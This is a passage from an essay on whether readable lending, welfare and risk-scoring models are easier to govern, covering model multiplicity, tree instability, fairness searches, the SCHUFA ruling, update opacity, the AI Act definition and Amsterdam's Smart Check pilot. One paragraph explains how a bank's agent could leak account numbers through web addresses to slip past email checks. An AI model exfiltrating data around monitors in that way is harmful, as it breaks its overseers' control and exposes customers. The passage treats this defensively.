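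Singh and Castillo think their scores may have agreed more because the scores had to meet extra conditions. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise someone's risk score, and error rates had to be similar across groups. Singh and Castillo did not list every possible score, so a fuller search might find more people whose prediction could change. Still, their result shows that having many competing models does not by itself mean that most decisions are arbitrary.

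Multiplicity can also affect some groups more than others. In a COMPAS dataset on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which measured changes in predicted probabilities of rearrest, reports 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The group most affected by the choice of model depends on the data and the measure, so a developer would have to check each case.

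### Why small trees change shape

Multiplicity also makes readable models unstable over time. A program usually builds a decision tree from the top, one question at a time, choosing whichever question best separates the cases. Suppose that among 100 past borrowers, asking about missed payments sorts 80 correctly and asking about debt sorts 79, so the program puts the payment question at the top. The next year the bank adds ten borrowers. The payment question sorts seven of them correctly and the debt question sorts nine. The totals are now 87 and 88, so the debt question goes to the top. Every later question then applies to a different group of people, so the rest of the tree may change too.

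Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) give a medical example in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, using data on radiotherapy and the return of sarcoma tumours. The tree they built from half the data had up to four questions in a row and used five facts about the patient. When they rebuilt it with all the data, it had at most two questions in a row and used two facts. A doctor who had learned to use the first tree would have had to start again with the second.

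Even the same data can produce different trees. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, reran a program that searches for good software settings, changing only its starting random numbers. The trees had different shapes and used different facts. With better settings, the trees' recommendations agreed 4.8 times as often, but the trees themselves varied just as much. The program learned from at most 200 labelled examples at a time, so a bank with thousands of loan records should expect less variation. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) proves that the instability due to a tree's shape disappears if the shape stabilizes as the data grow, but more data don't guarantee that it will.

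Points scores can be unstable too. Rayegan and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fitted the same kind of formula to 20 samples of software project data. Some facts raised the estimated effort in certain samples and lowered it in others. Anyone could read each formula, but two managers who read different ones might have drawn opposite conclusions.

Developers can reduce this instability if they accept some loss of accuracy. Bertsimas and Digalakis train many trees and choose one that resembles those built from earlier data. With this method, the sarcoma tree's questions stayed the same when the data doubled, and only one threshold changed. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% but lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76.

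Another remedy is to average many models, but a person can't easily read an average of several hundred trees. Averaging also doesn't always help. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) found in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* that averaging models trained on random parts of the data made unstable methods more stable but could make stable ones less stable.

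People affected by the system may follow good advice and still not benefit if the model changes. The bank might truthfully tell an applicant that one more year in the job would bring approval. If it rebuilds its model before the year is up, job tenure may no longer count. Singh and Castillo similarly worry that prisoners' progress might not lower their risk scores if a new model gave less weight to what they had improved.

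### Why this refusal, and why this model

Under rule A, the bank can tell applicant 1 that it refused the loan because of a missed payment. This explanation is complete and accurate, and the applicant can check it against the rule. But it does not explain why the bank chose rule A over two equally accurate rules that would have led to approval.

The bank would refuse applicant 9 under any of the three rules, but the reason would be a missed payment under rule A, high debt under rule B and a short job history under rule C. Paying off debt would help only if the bank used rule B. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity, meaning that equally good models reach the same decision on different grounds. It arises even when every explanation is faithful, so this problem is separate from post-hoc methods disagreeing about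 a single model.

The development record that Selbst and Barocas recommend could answer applicant 1's question if it showed which models the bank tried, how they performed and why the bank chose one over the others. The bank might have a good reason, such as that payment records may be harder to fake than job histories.

People who favour interpretable systems can rightly reply that opaque models have the same problem. A bank that retrained its neural network from different random weights could get one that was just as accurate but refused different people. Readable models have an advantage if they are simple enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that it is infeasible to list every near-best model for complex types of model, whereas researchers can already do so for small decision trees. An overseer of a small tree may therefore be able to learn exactly which applicants another near-best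 tree would have treated differently. Multiplicity is not a reason to choose a neural network, but it does limit what an overseer can learn by reading one model.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity can also be useful, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the one that does least harm to a disadvantaged group. Suppose applicants 5, 7, 9 and 10 are women and the other six are men. The bank approves half the women and half the men under rule A or rule B. It approves one of the four women and four of the six men under rule C, perhaps because career breaks shorten women's time in their current job. The bank can't defend rule C on grounds of accuracy, because rules A and B are just as accurate.

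This argument can be made under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. If a lender's model has this effect, the lender can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, the plaintiff can then point to an alternative that would serve the purpose equally well with less disparity. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that because such alternatives are likely to exist, companies should have to search for them before anyone sues.

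Some lenders already compare many models to find a fairer one. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others searched much less thoroughly, and interviewees complained that regulators had given no clear guidance on how to test for disparities.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that a company can stop searching once the improvement it expects from training another model is too small to justify the effort, even though one more attempt could always turn up a fairer model. The search may also achieve little. In Catalonia, the largest gap in error rates between groups was about 5 percentage points for the scores chosen for fairness, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. But the largest gap already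 averaged about 6 for scores trained without regard to groups, so most of the improvement did not come from choosing scores for fairness. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that narrowing gaps between groups can make individual outcomes more arbitrary.

The legal pressure to search has recently weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026 (the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The disparate impact test had been in those rules since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer group helping to challenge the change in court. Two civil society organisations filed that lawsuit in October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped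 enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Lenders still face strict rules in some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

### Sending disputed cases to a person

Disagreement between models can also show which cases deserve a closer look. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio for each person. If n₁ of the near-best models say yes and n₀ say no, then

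conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. For each of applicants 1 to 6 it is 1/3, and for the other four it is 0. The bank could let its rule decide the last four cases and give the first six to a loan officer.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help companies meet the EU AI Act's requirements to report how accurately a system performs for specific people. They acknowledge that sending disputed cases to human reviewers would go beyond what the Act requires. The method works for any type of model, including neural networks, but a ratio of 0 proves little if the developer compared only a few similar models.

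Review also takes staff time. If near-best models disagree on half of all cases, as near-best trees did on the COMPAS data, the bank would save much less by automating. The bank could limit reviews to people with high conflict ratios. Without information that the models lacked, such as why applicant 1 missed a payment, a loan officer might only replace one arbitrary decision with another.

Singh and Castillo suggest settling disagreements in the person's favour instead, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with scores trained only for accuracy, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where a false alarm may keep someone in prison. It is harder to defend for loans. If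 the bank approved everyone who passes at least one of its three rules, it would lend to applicants 1 to 8, three of whom did not repay.

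## Where the governed system begins and ends

If the bank sends applicants 1 to 6 to a loan officer, the officer decides those six cases instead of rule A, perhaps after phoning an applicant's employer. A regulator who had read only rule A would not know how the officer decides. Before judging whether the bank lends fairly, the regulator has to decide how much of the bank's lending process to examine.

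The governance boundary is the line around what an overseer can observe, is responsible for and can correct. At the bank, it depends on four other boundaries:

- between the model and the way staff use it
- between one version of the model and the next
- between the bank's part of the work and the parts that other companies do
- between software that the law covers and software that it leaves out

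Making the model readable doesn't settle where any of these lines should go, although it can make a badly drawn line easier to notice.

### A scoring model and a copilot

The system-in-use includes the loan officer and the forms, records and managers around the model. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) compares two lending systems in which these surroundings matter to different degrees. One is a scoring model, much like the bank's network, that estimates how risky a loan would be. The other is a copilot, a language model that helps underwriters assess loan applications. An underwriter still makes each decision, but the copilot may influence which facts they notice and how they write up their reasons.

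The study concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many organisations know of the framework, and Simons and Broniatowski wanted to understand why fewer of them put it into practice. They suspected that it suits some systems better than others. They call the match between the framework and a system-in-use structural fit, and divide it into three parts:

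- **Meaning determinacy** is high when people across the organisation share a stable view of what the system is for, how they may use it and what counts as good performance.
- **Closure** is high when actual use stays connected to the system's purpose, its design and the criteria for evaluating it. A copilot that the bank bought to summarise documents would do badly here if underwriters began to let it write their reasons for refusal and nobody evaluated those.
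- **Boundary containment** is high when the sources of risk, the harms, the evidence, the means of correction and the authority to act all lie inside the governance boundary. The bank's readable loan score would do badly here if a credit bureau changed its definition of a missed payment, because the bank could neither see the change nor reverse it.

Simons and Broniatowski asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to play four roles instead of observing a real lender. The roles were an executive of the whole enterprise, an executive in charge of one business line, a middle manager, and the owner of the system. In each role, the model applied the framework to both systems in three hard cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and a gradual change in working habits that left staff relying too much on the system. With five responses for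 each of the 24 combinations, this produced 120 responses.

In a separate step, a language model scored every response 0, 1 or 2 on each of the three parts of structural fit. A response had full structural fit only if it scored 2 on all three. The model also judged whether the response had governance value, meaning that it would improve the organisation's ability to see problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. To count as reducing risk, a response also had to describe a concrete way to make harm less likely or less severe.

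| Responses that met the full standard | Scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning determinacy | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Closure | 60 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| Boundary containment | 60 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Full structural fit | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Simons and Broniatowski think the scoring model did better because it has familiar points of control, such as cut-offs, validation results and tests for unequal treatment. A manager who finds that the model refuses too many women can order a new validation or change a cut-off. If the copilot leads to the same result, the cause might be how it words its summaries or how much underwriters trust them, so it is harder to know what to change.

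The simulated staff gave about as many responses with governance value for the copilot as for the scoring model, but fewer of the copilot responses reduced risk. Of the 30 copilot responses with governance value, 19 lacked full structural fit, and none of those reduced risk. Five of the other 11 did, compared with 17 of 27 for the scoring model. With only 11 copilot responses, that remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

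Noticing a problem was also not enough to fix it. In the hard case about overreliance on the copilot, 16 of 20 responses had full structural fit, but none plausibly reduced the risk.

The simulated person's role mattered even more than the type of system. All 30 responses from the enterprise executive had governance value, compared with 18 from the line executive, six from the middle manager and three from the system owner. Every response got full marks for understanding its role and for saying who was responsible for what, so the lower-ranking roles had that knowledge but lacked the authority to change anything. This counts against the strong version of the opacity claim, though less than it appears to, because the scoring rules gave credit for connecting a problem to someone with authority, and an executive already has that authority.

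The study gives some support to the idea that a bounded, legible model is easier to govern, but it cannot show whether boundedness or legibility helps. The scoring model has one job and one kind of output, while the copilot is both harder to understand and more entangled in people's work. Simons and Broniatowski also use "legible" broadly. The points of control they list would exist for the bank's unreadable neural network as well as its points table.

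To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would need to compare at least four systems: a points table and a neural network, each used once with a fixed cut-off and once as advice that loan officers could ignore. If both models were easy to govern with a cut-off and hard to govern as advice, opacity would not be the main problem.

The simulation has other weaknesses. The responses and the scores both came from language models, which may have absorbed the common opinion that language models are hard to govern. The statistical tests can show that the gap would probably reappear if someone ran the same prompts again, but not that it exists in banks. Simons and Broniatowski describe the scoring as a tool for building theory and want to repeat the study with people.

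The perfect results for meaning determinacy probably also reflect the prompts, which stated each system's purpose clearly. Real organisations disagree about the purpose and meaning of even a readable score, as the American counties using the Public Safety Assessment do. The scoring model might have proved harder to govern in a study that allowed for such disagreement.

### When a score is already the decision

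A lender that buys credit scores may know less about them than the company that sells them. In Germany, many lenders use scores from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau that predicts how likely people are to make their payments. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to rule on whether SCHUFA or the lender makes the decision when a low score leads to a refusal.

The case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

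EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court that had referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

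The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would generally be unable to explain the score because it did not have the information. The applicant would therefore face an opaque decision even if SCHUFA's formula were as simple as the bank's points table. The ruling closes this gap by establishing that the score itself can count as a decision, without requiring a different kind of model.

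But the ruling also makes a score's legal status depend on what lenders do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. A lender might instead respond to low scores by checking applicants' payslips, and then approve half of those applicants. In that case, the same score from the same formula would probably not count as a decision. An overseer therefore needs the lender's records as well as the formula to determine whether a score is a decision.

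### Outcomes spread over several models and tools

The SCHUFA case involved two companies and one number, but an agentic loan system may involve more companies and dozens of steps. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) is mainly concerned with the possibility that an institution could keep a record of every step and still be unable to work out what happened. Khipus are the knotted cords that the Incas used to keep records, and many of them have outlasted the institutions that could read them.

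Imagine that the bank's agentic system refuses a self-employed applicant, who complains a year later. One company's language model planned the steps, another company's tool fetched the applicant's bank statements, the bank's points table gave a total of 14, and a loan officer pressed "confirm". Tallam distinguishes three problems that an investigator might meet:

| Problem with the evidence | Example at the bank | What Tallam recommends |
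|---|---|---|
| Missing | The log shows a request for bank statements but not what came back | Recover the record or be less confident in the conclusion |
| Ambiguous | The log shows that the officer opened the file, but not whether they considered changing the result | Review the case and let people dispute the interpretation |
| Structurally unreadable | The companies' logs share no case number, so nobody can tell which statements belonged to which refusal | Block or restrict the action, or investigate further before treating the result as settled |

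The points table would remain readable. Anyone could check that its inputs gave a total of 14, but not whether those inputs came from the right person's bank statements. Tallam describes such systems as "locally explainable while remaining institutionally illegible".

Tallam wants organisations to design systems so that an outsider can reconstruct a case later. The records should connect all the steps and show who the system was acting for, who had authorised it and which version of the software ran. They should also show what evidence the system used, what it could have used but didn't, and what it had no permission to see. If the bank logged only the documents the agent opened, for example, it might never learn that an applicant's tax records would have changed the result.

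Tallam also thinks that the right thing to govern depends on the question. A developer investigating a dangerous ability may need to examine only the language model, but an applicant's complaint concerns every step that led to the refusal. Tallam's rule is to choose the smallest unit that still includes the causes and responsibilities relevant to the judgement. The rule is sensible, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often investigators fail to reconstruct a case.

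Even with good records, an agent may be able to do things that no rule covers. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between what a system can do, which depends on its tools, and what its rules cover. Suppose the bank's agent can query a customer database, send emails and open web pages. The bank checks the agent's emails for account numbers, but the agent could still send one out by putting it in a web address and opening the page. Other rules may cover things the agent cannot do, which can make the bank feel safer than it is.

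McCann, who works for a software company, recommends sending every action through a single checkpoint that can block it. This would at least ensure that the rules applied to every tool. But McCann acknowledges that the checkpoint would enforce a bad policy just as reliably as a good one. If the bank's policy allowed the agent to open web pages, the account number would still get out.

Opacity makes this gap more dangerous but does not create it, since a short hand-written script with access to the same tools could leak the same data. A programmer can read the script and see whether it ever puts account numbers into web addresses. The bank usually cannot rule this out for a language model by inspecting it, so it has to restrict the tools or check what passes through them.

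### One version and the next

Suppose the bank reduces the points for a clean payment record from 10 to 8 and leaves the pass mark at 15. Someone with a clean payment record, high debt and three years in the job used to score 16 and now scores 14, so they would be refused. A clerk with the old and new tables can find everyone whose result would change. Of the 24 possible combinations of answers, only one other goes from approval to refusal, which is a clean payment record with low debt and less than a year in the job. The bank could not list every changed result like this if it retrained its neural network.

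Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, say this can happen for several reasons. The organisation may not have kept usable records of the change, or the people using the system may be unable to get the records in time or find them too technical to use. All of this can happen with a points table. If the bank published only the new table, a refused applicant could see why they had scored 14 but not why they would have passed last year.

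Something similar happened in Germany in March 2026, when SCHUFA introduced a much simpler credit score. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the new score uses 12 criteria, down from 250. SCHUFA says that people can add up the points for each criterion to get a total between 100 and 999. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) also reports that people can calculate their own score.

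The change still led to complaints. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analysed cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Some said their rating had fallen although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One person's rating had risen under the old system and dropped sharply under the new one a day later. Another person, who reported over €300,000 available and no debts, objected to a score of 695. Some people who asked SCHUFA about their results received only general explanations.

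People can add up their new score, but that doesn't explain why it differs from the old one, particularly since SCHUFA had treated the details of its earlier scoring as a trade secret. SCHUFA also told people that the two scores were not directly comparable, which may be true but doesn't help someone who wants to know why their rating fell.

The complaints also suggest that readability was useful. People were able to object to losing points for moving home, changing to a cheaper provider or not having had a credit card for long because SCHUFA had disclosed these criteria. The advice centres selected particularly striking cases, and people whose ratings improved had little reason to complain, so the report cannot show how common the problems are, as vzbv itself warns.

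Someone may also understand the new score while their lender still uses an older one. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry-specific scores had switched to the new one, and SCHUFA expected about 50% to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch. Until a lender switches, publishing the new formula does little to help its applicants understand its decisions.

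The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". This includes any change to the system's intended purpose, and any change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that smaller changes can still matter to the people who rely on the system.

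In one hypothetical case, a hospital system advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep monitoring them. After eight months, the provider retrains the system because new software in the hospital's scanners has changed its inputs. Overall performance improves slightly, so the Act does not require another assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases has changed. Doctors who have learned when to trust the old version may misjudge the new one.

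If a patient is then harmed, the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the update. A readable model would not solve this by itself, because a doctor treating a stroke has no time to compare two versions. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short on-screen notice of which recommendations have changed and for whom, with fuller records for auditors.

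Notices about every update would soon lead people to ignore them. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose measuring how far a system has moved since its launch. Let m(t₀) be a list of measurements at launch, m(tᵢ) the same measurements after update i, Δ the distance between the two lists and ε a threshold. The provider then tells users about the update if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Suppose the bank's network approved 60% of all applicants at launch and 40% of those with under three years in their job. After retraining, it approves 61% and 28%. The absolute differences add up to a distance of |0.61 − 0.60| + |0.28 − 0.40| = 0.13. With a threshold of 0.10, the bank would have to tell its loan officers about the change. If it had measured only the overall approval rate, the distance would be 0.01 and it would not have to tell them.

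The rule is therefore only as good as the choice of measurements and threshold. Comparing every version with the original catches a series of small changes that add up to a large one. But once the system has moved past the threshold, the rule requires a notice even for later updates that change almost nothing. The bank could avoid this by comparing later versions with the one described in the most recent notice, since its staff would by then be learning to work with that version.

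### What the law counts as AI

The AI Act's rules on modifications apply only to software that counts as an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on this definition in February 2025 and issued the formal version in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation.

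The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, of which inference does the most to separate AI from other software. Systems that learn from data can infer, and so can some that reason from knowledge that people have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The guidelines leave out four groups of simpler systems:

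- systems that improve or speed up well-established mathematical methods, with linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods
- basic data processing, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed rules
- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

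The bank's neural network learns from data and is clearly an AI system. The loan score probably isn't one if a credit officer chose its points, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. This is not entirely clear, since people also define the rules in expert systems, which can count as AI systems. The Commission seems to distinguish expert systems, which draw conclusions from their rules, from basic software, which only executes them. It is hard to say which description fits the loan score, a table that adds up three numbers.

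If a statistician derived the points by logistic regression, it is disputed whether the system meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The guidelines appear to exclude regression because it does not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggest that long-established use is a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression does meet the definition. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, predicts that the exclusion will be welcome but finds no obvious logic behind which examples the Commission includes and leaves out.

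The bank could therefore face different rules for the same points table, depending on how it chose the points. An exclusion for regression could also exempt models that do serious harm. The hospital's one-line cost formula, for example, could fall outside the Act if a statistician had derived it by regression.

The Act's main duties often don't apply even to software that counts as AI. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed the duties for those uses, including duties to explain decisions. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,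 a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Data protection law draws a different boundary. The CJEU asked whether SCHUFA's score was automated and how strongly it affected people, and did not have to decide whether it was AI. By that test, SCHUFA's new 12-criterion score would also be a decision if a lender almost always followed it, whether or not the AI Act covers the method behind it.

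AI may be hard to define partly because people treat it as a single kind of thing. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how so many different techniques came to seem like one object, and argues that the term's "strategic vagueness" serves the people who promote it. Critics can also make AI seem like one thing when they argue about what "AI" will do without questioning the category. Bender (2026) similarly complains that the term covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, translates texts and recommends products. Suchman wants people to pay more attention to particular techniques, where organisations use them and what effects they have.

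This objection is useful because the opacity claim fits large language models much better than points tables. Still, legislators need some general categories, and a law that listed every technique separately would soon be out of date. They could instead regulate a use, such as deciding who gets credit, whatever software the lender chooses. That would cover the points table, the neural network and the copilot. It would work less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The AI Act deals with those models in a separate chapter.

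## Readable public systems that proved hard to govern

A law that regulated uses instead of techniques would cover a welfare agency's averaging formula as well as its neural network. Governments have had serious trouble with simple systems. Amsterdam tested a learned model that officials could read input by input. Austria's employment service built a regression formula but was never able to use it nationwide. Australia's welfare agency divided people's annual income by 26 and sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of them.

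### How Smart Check added up a score

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation, choose them more accurately and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

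Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a close relative of the pneumonia model that revealed the asthma rule. A training program builds thousands of tiny decision trees, each of which uses only one input and corrects a little of the error left by the trees before it. Adding up all the trees for one input gives a graph of how much each value of that input raises or lowers the total. Some EBMs also include tables for pairs of inputs. Without those, the score for an applicant with inputs x₁ to x₁₅ is:

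s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here b is a starting value, each f is one of the graphs, and the second line turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The city sent an application for investigation if it scored above 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who analysed the model. A score of 0.56 corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

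Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −0.30. An applicant gets +0.35 for an earlier benefit application, +0.20 for their assets, +0.15 for having three addresses on file and −0.10 from the other 12 inputs together. Including b, the total is 0.30 and the score is 0.57, so the city investigates. If the applicant had only one address on file and got −0.05 for it, the total would be 0.10 and the score 0.52, and the application would go through. An official could accurately explain the decision to the applicant in these terms.

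The model's inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, also lists income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply it to foreigners, the model could learn to do the same, and its graphs would still look reasonable.

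### Bias in testing

Before using the model on live applications, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

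Nationality was not an input, so nobody could have found these results by reading the graphs. The city detected the bias by comparing outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm.

Even with the outcomes, the city had to decide what to count as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
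| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

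No choice of graphs could have equalised all four measures. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others counted as investigation-worthy. Suppose a new model caught 60% of the investigation-worthy people in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 282 correctly and 159 wrongly, so 36% of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 360 correctly and 120 wrongly, so 25% would be wrong. The groups would be equal on the third measure but not on the other three.

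When the groups' underlying rates differ, it is mathematically impossible to achieve equality on every measure of bias at once, but a bad model can sometimes improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data held 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and caseworkers had labelled 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating. The program could count each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, and swap these weights for the unlabelled cases. Half of each group's weighted cases would then be labelled as worth investigating, so the data would give the model less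 basis for treating signs of foreign nationality as signs of error.

In tests, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city did not know this because it had not compared applicants with and without children.

### The pilot

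In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias changed direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in tests | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

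The pattern in the pilot matches the caseworkers' own, perhaps by coincidence. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, despite having several versions of the model and its code. The gap between men and women might be partly due to chance. If 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would be 22%. A model that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

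Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model performed better and produced fewer false positives in the final evaluation, which was inconclusive about whether it discriminated. Both comparisons with the old process are unreliable because sources also disagree about how the pilot was run. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which would have left no caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications.

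Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. If 7% of new applications needed investigating, instead of half, those odds should be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.10, or a probability of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, whether the model was an EBM or a neural network. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversed bias the harder problem.

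Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

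Others had asked the city much earlier to stop. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, went through the model's variables with the developers in 2021. It objected to some of them, including age, which the developers removed. In March 2022 the council concluded that the whole experiment should end, partly because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Being able to read the model helped the council change an input, but gave it no power over whether the city used the model.

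### What an Austrian job score meant

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, wanted a formula to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. According to a 2023 ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), the formula used ten kinds of information, including age group, gender, education, health, caring duties and previous career, to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances. The AMS planned to make its advisers use the formula from January 2021, and to give the most support to the middle group.

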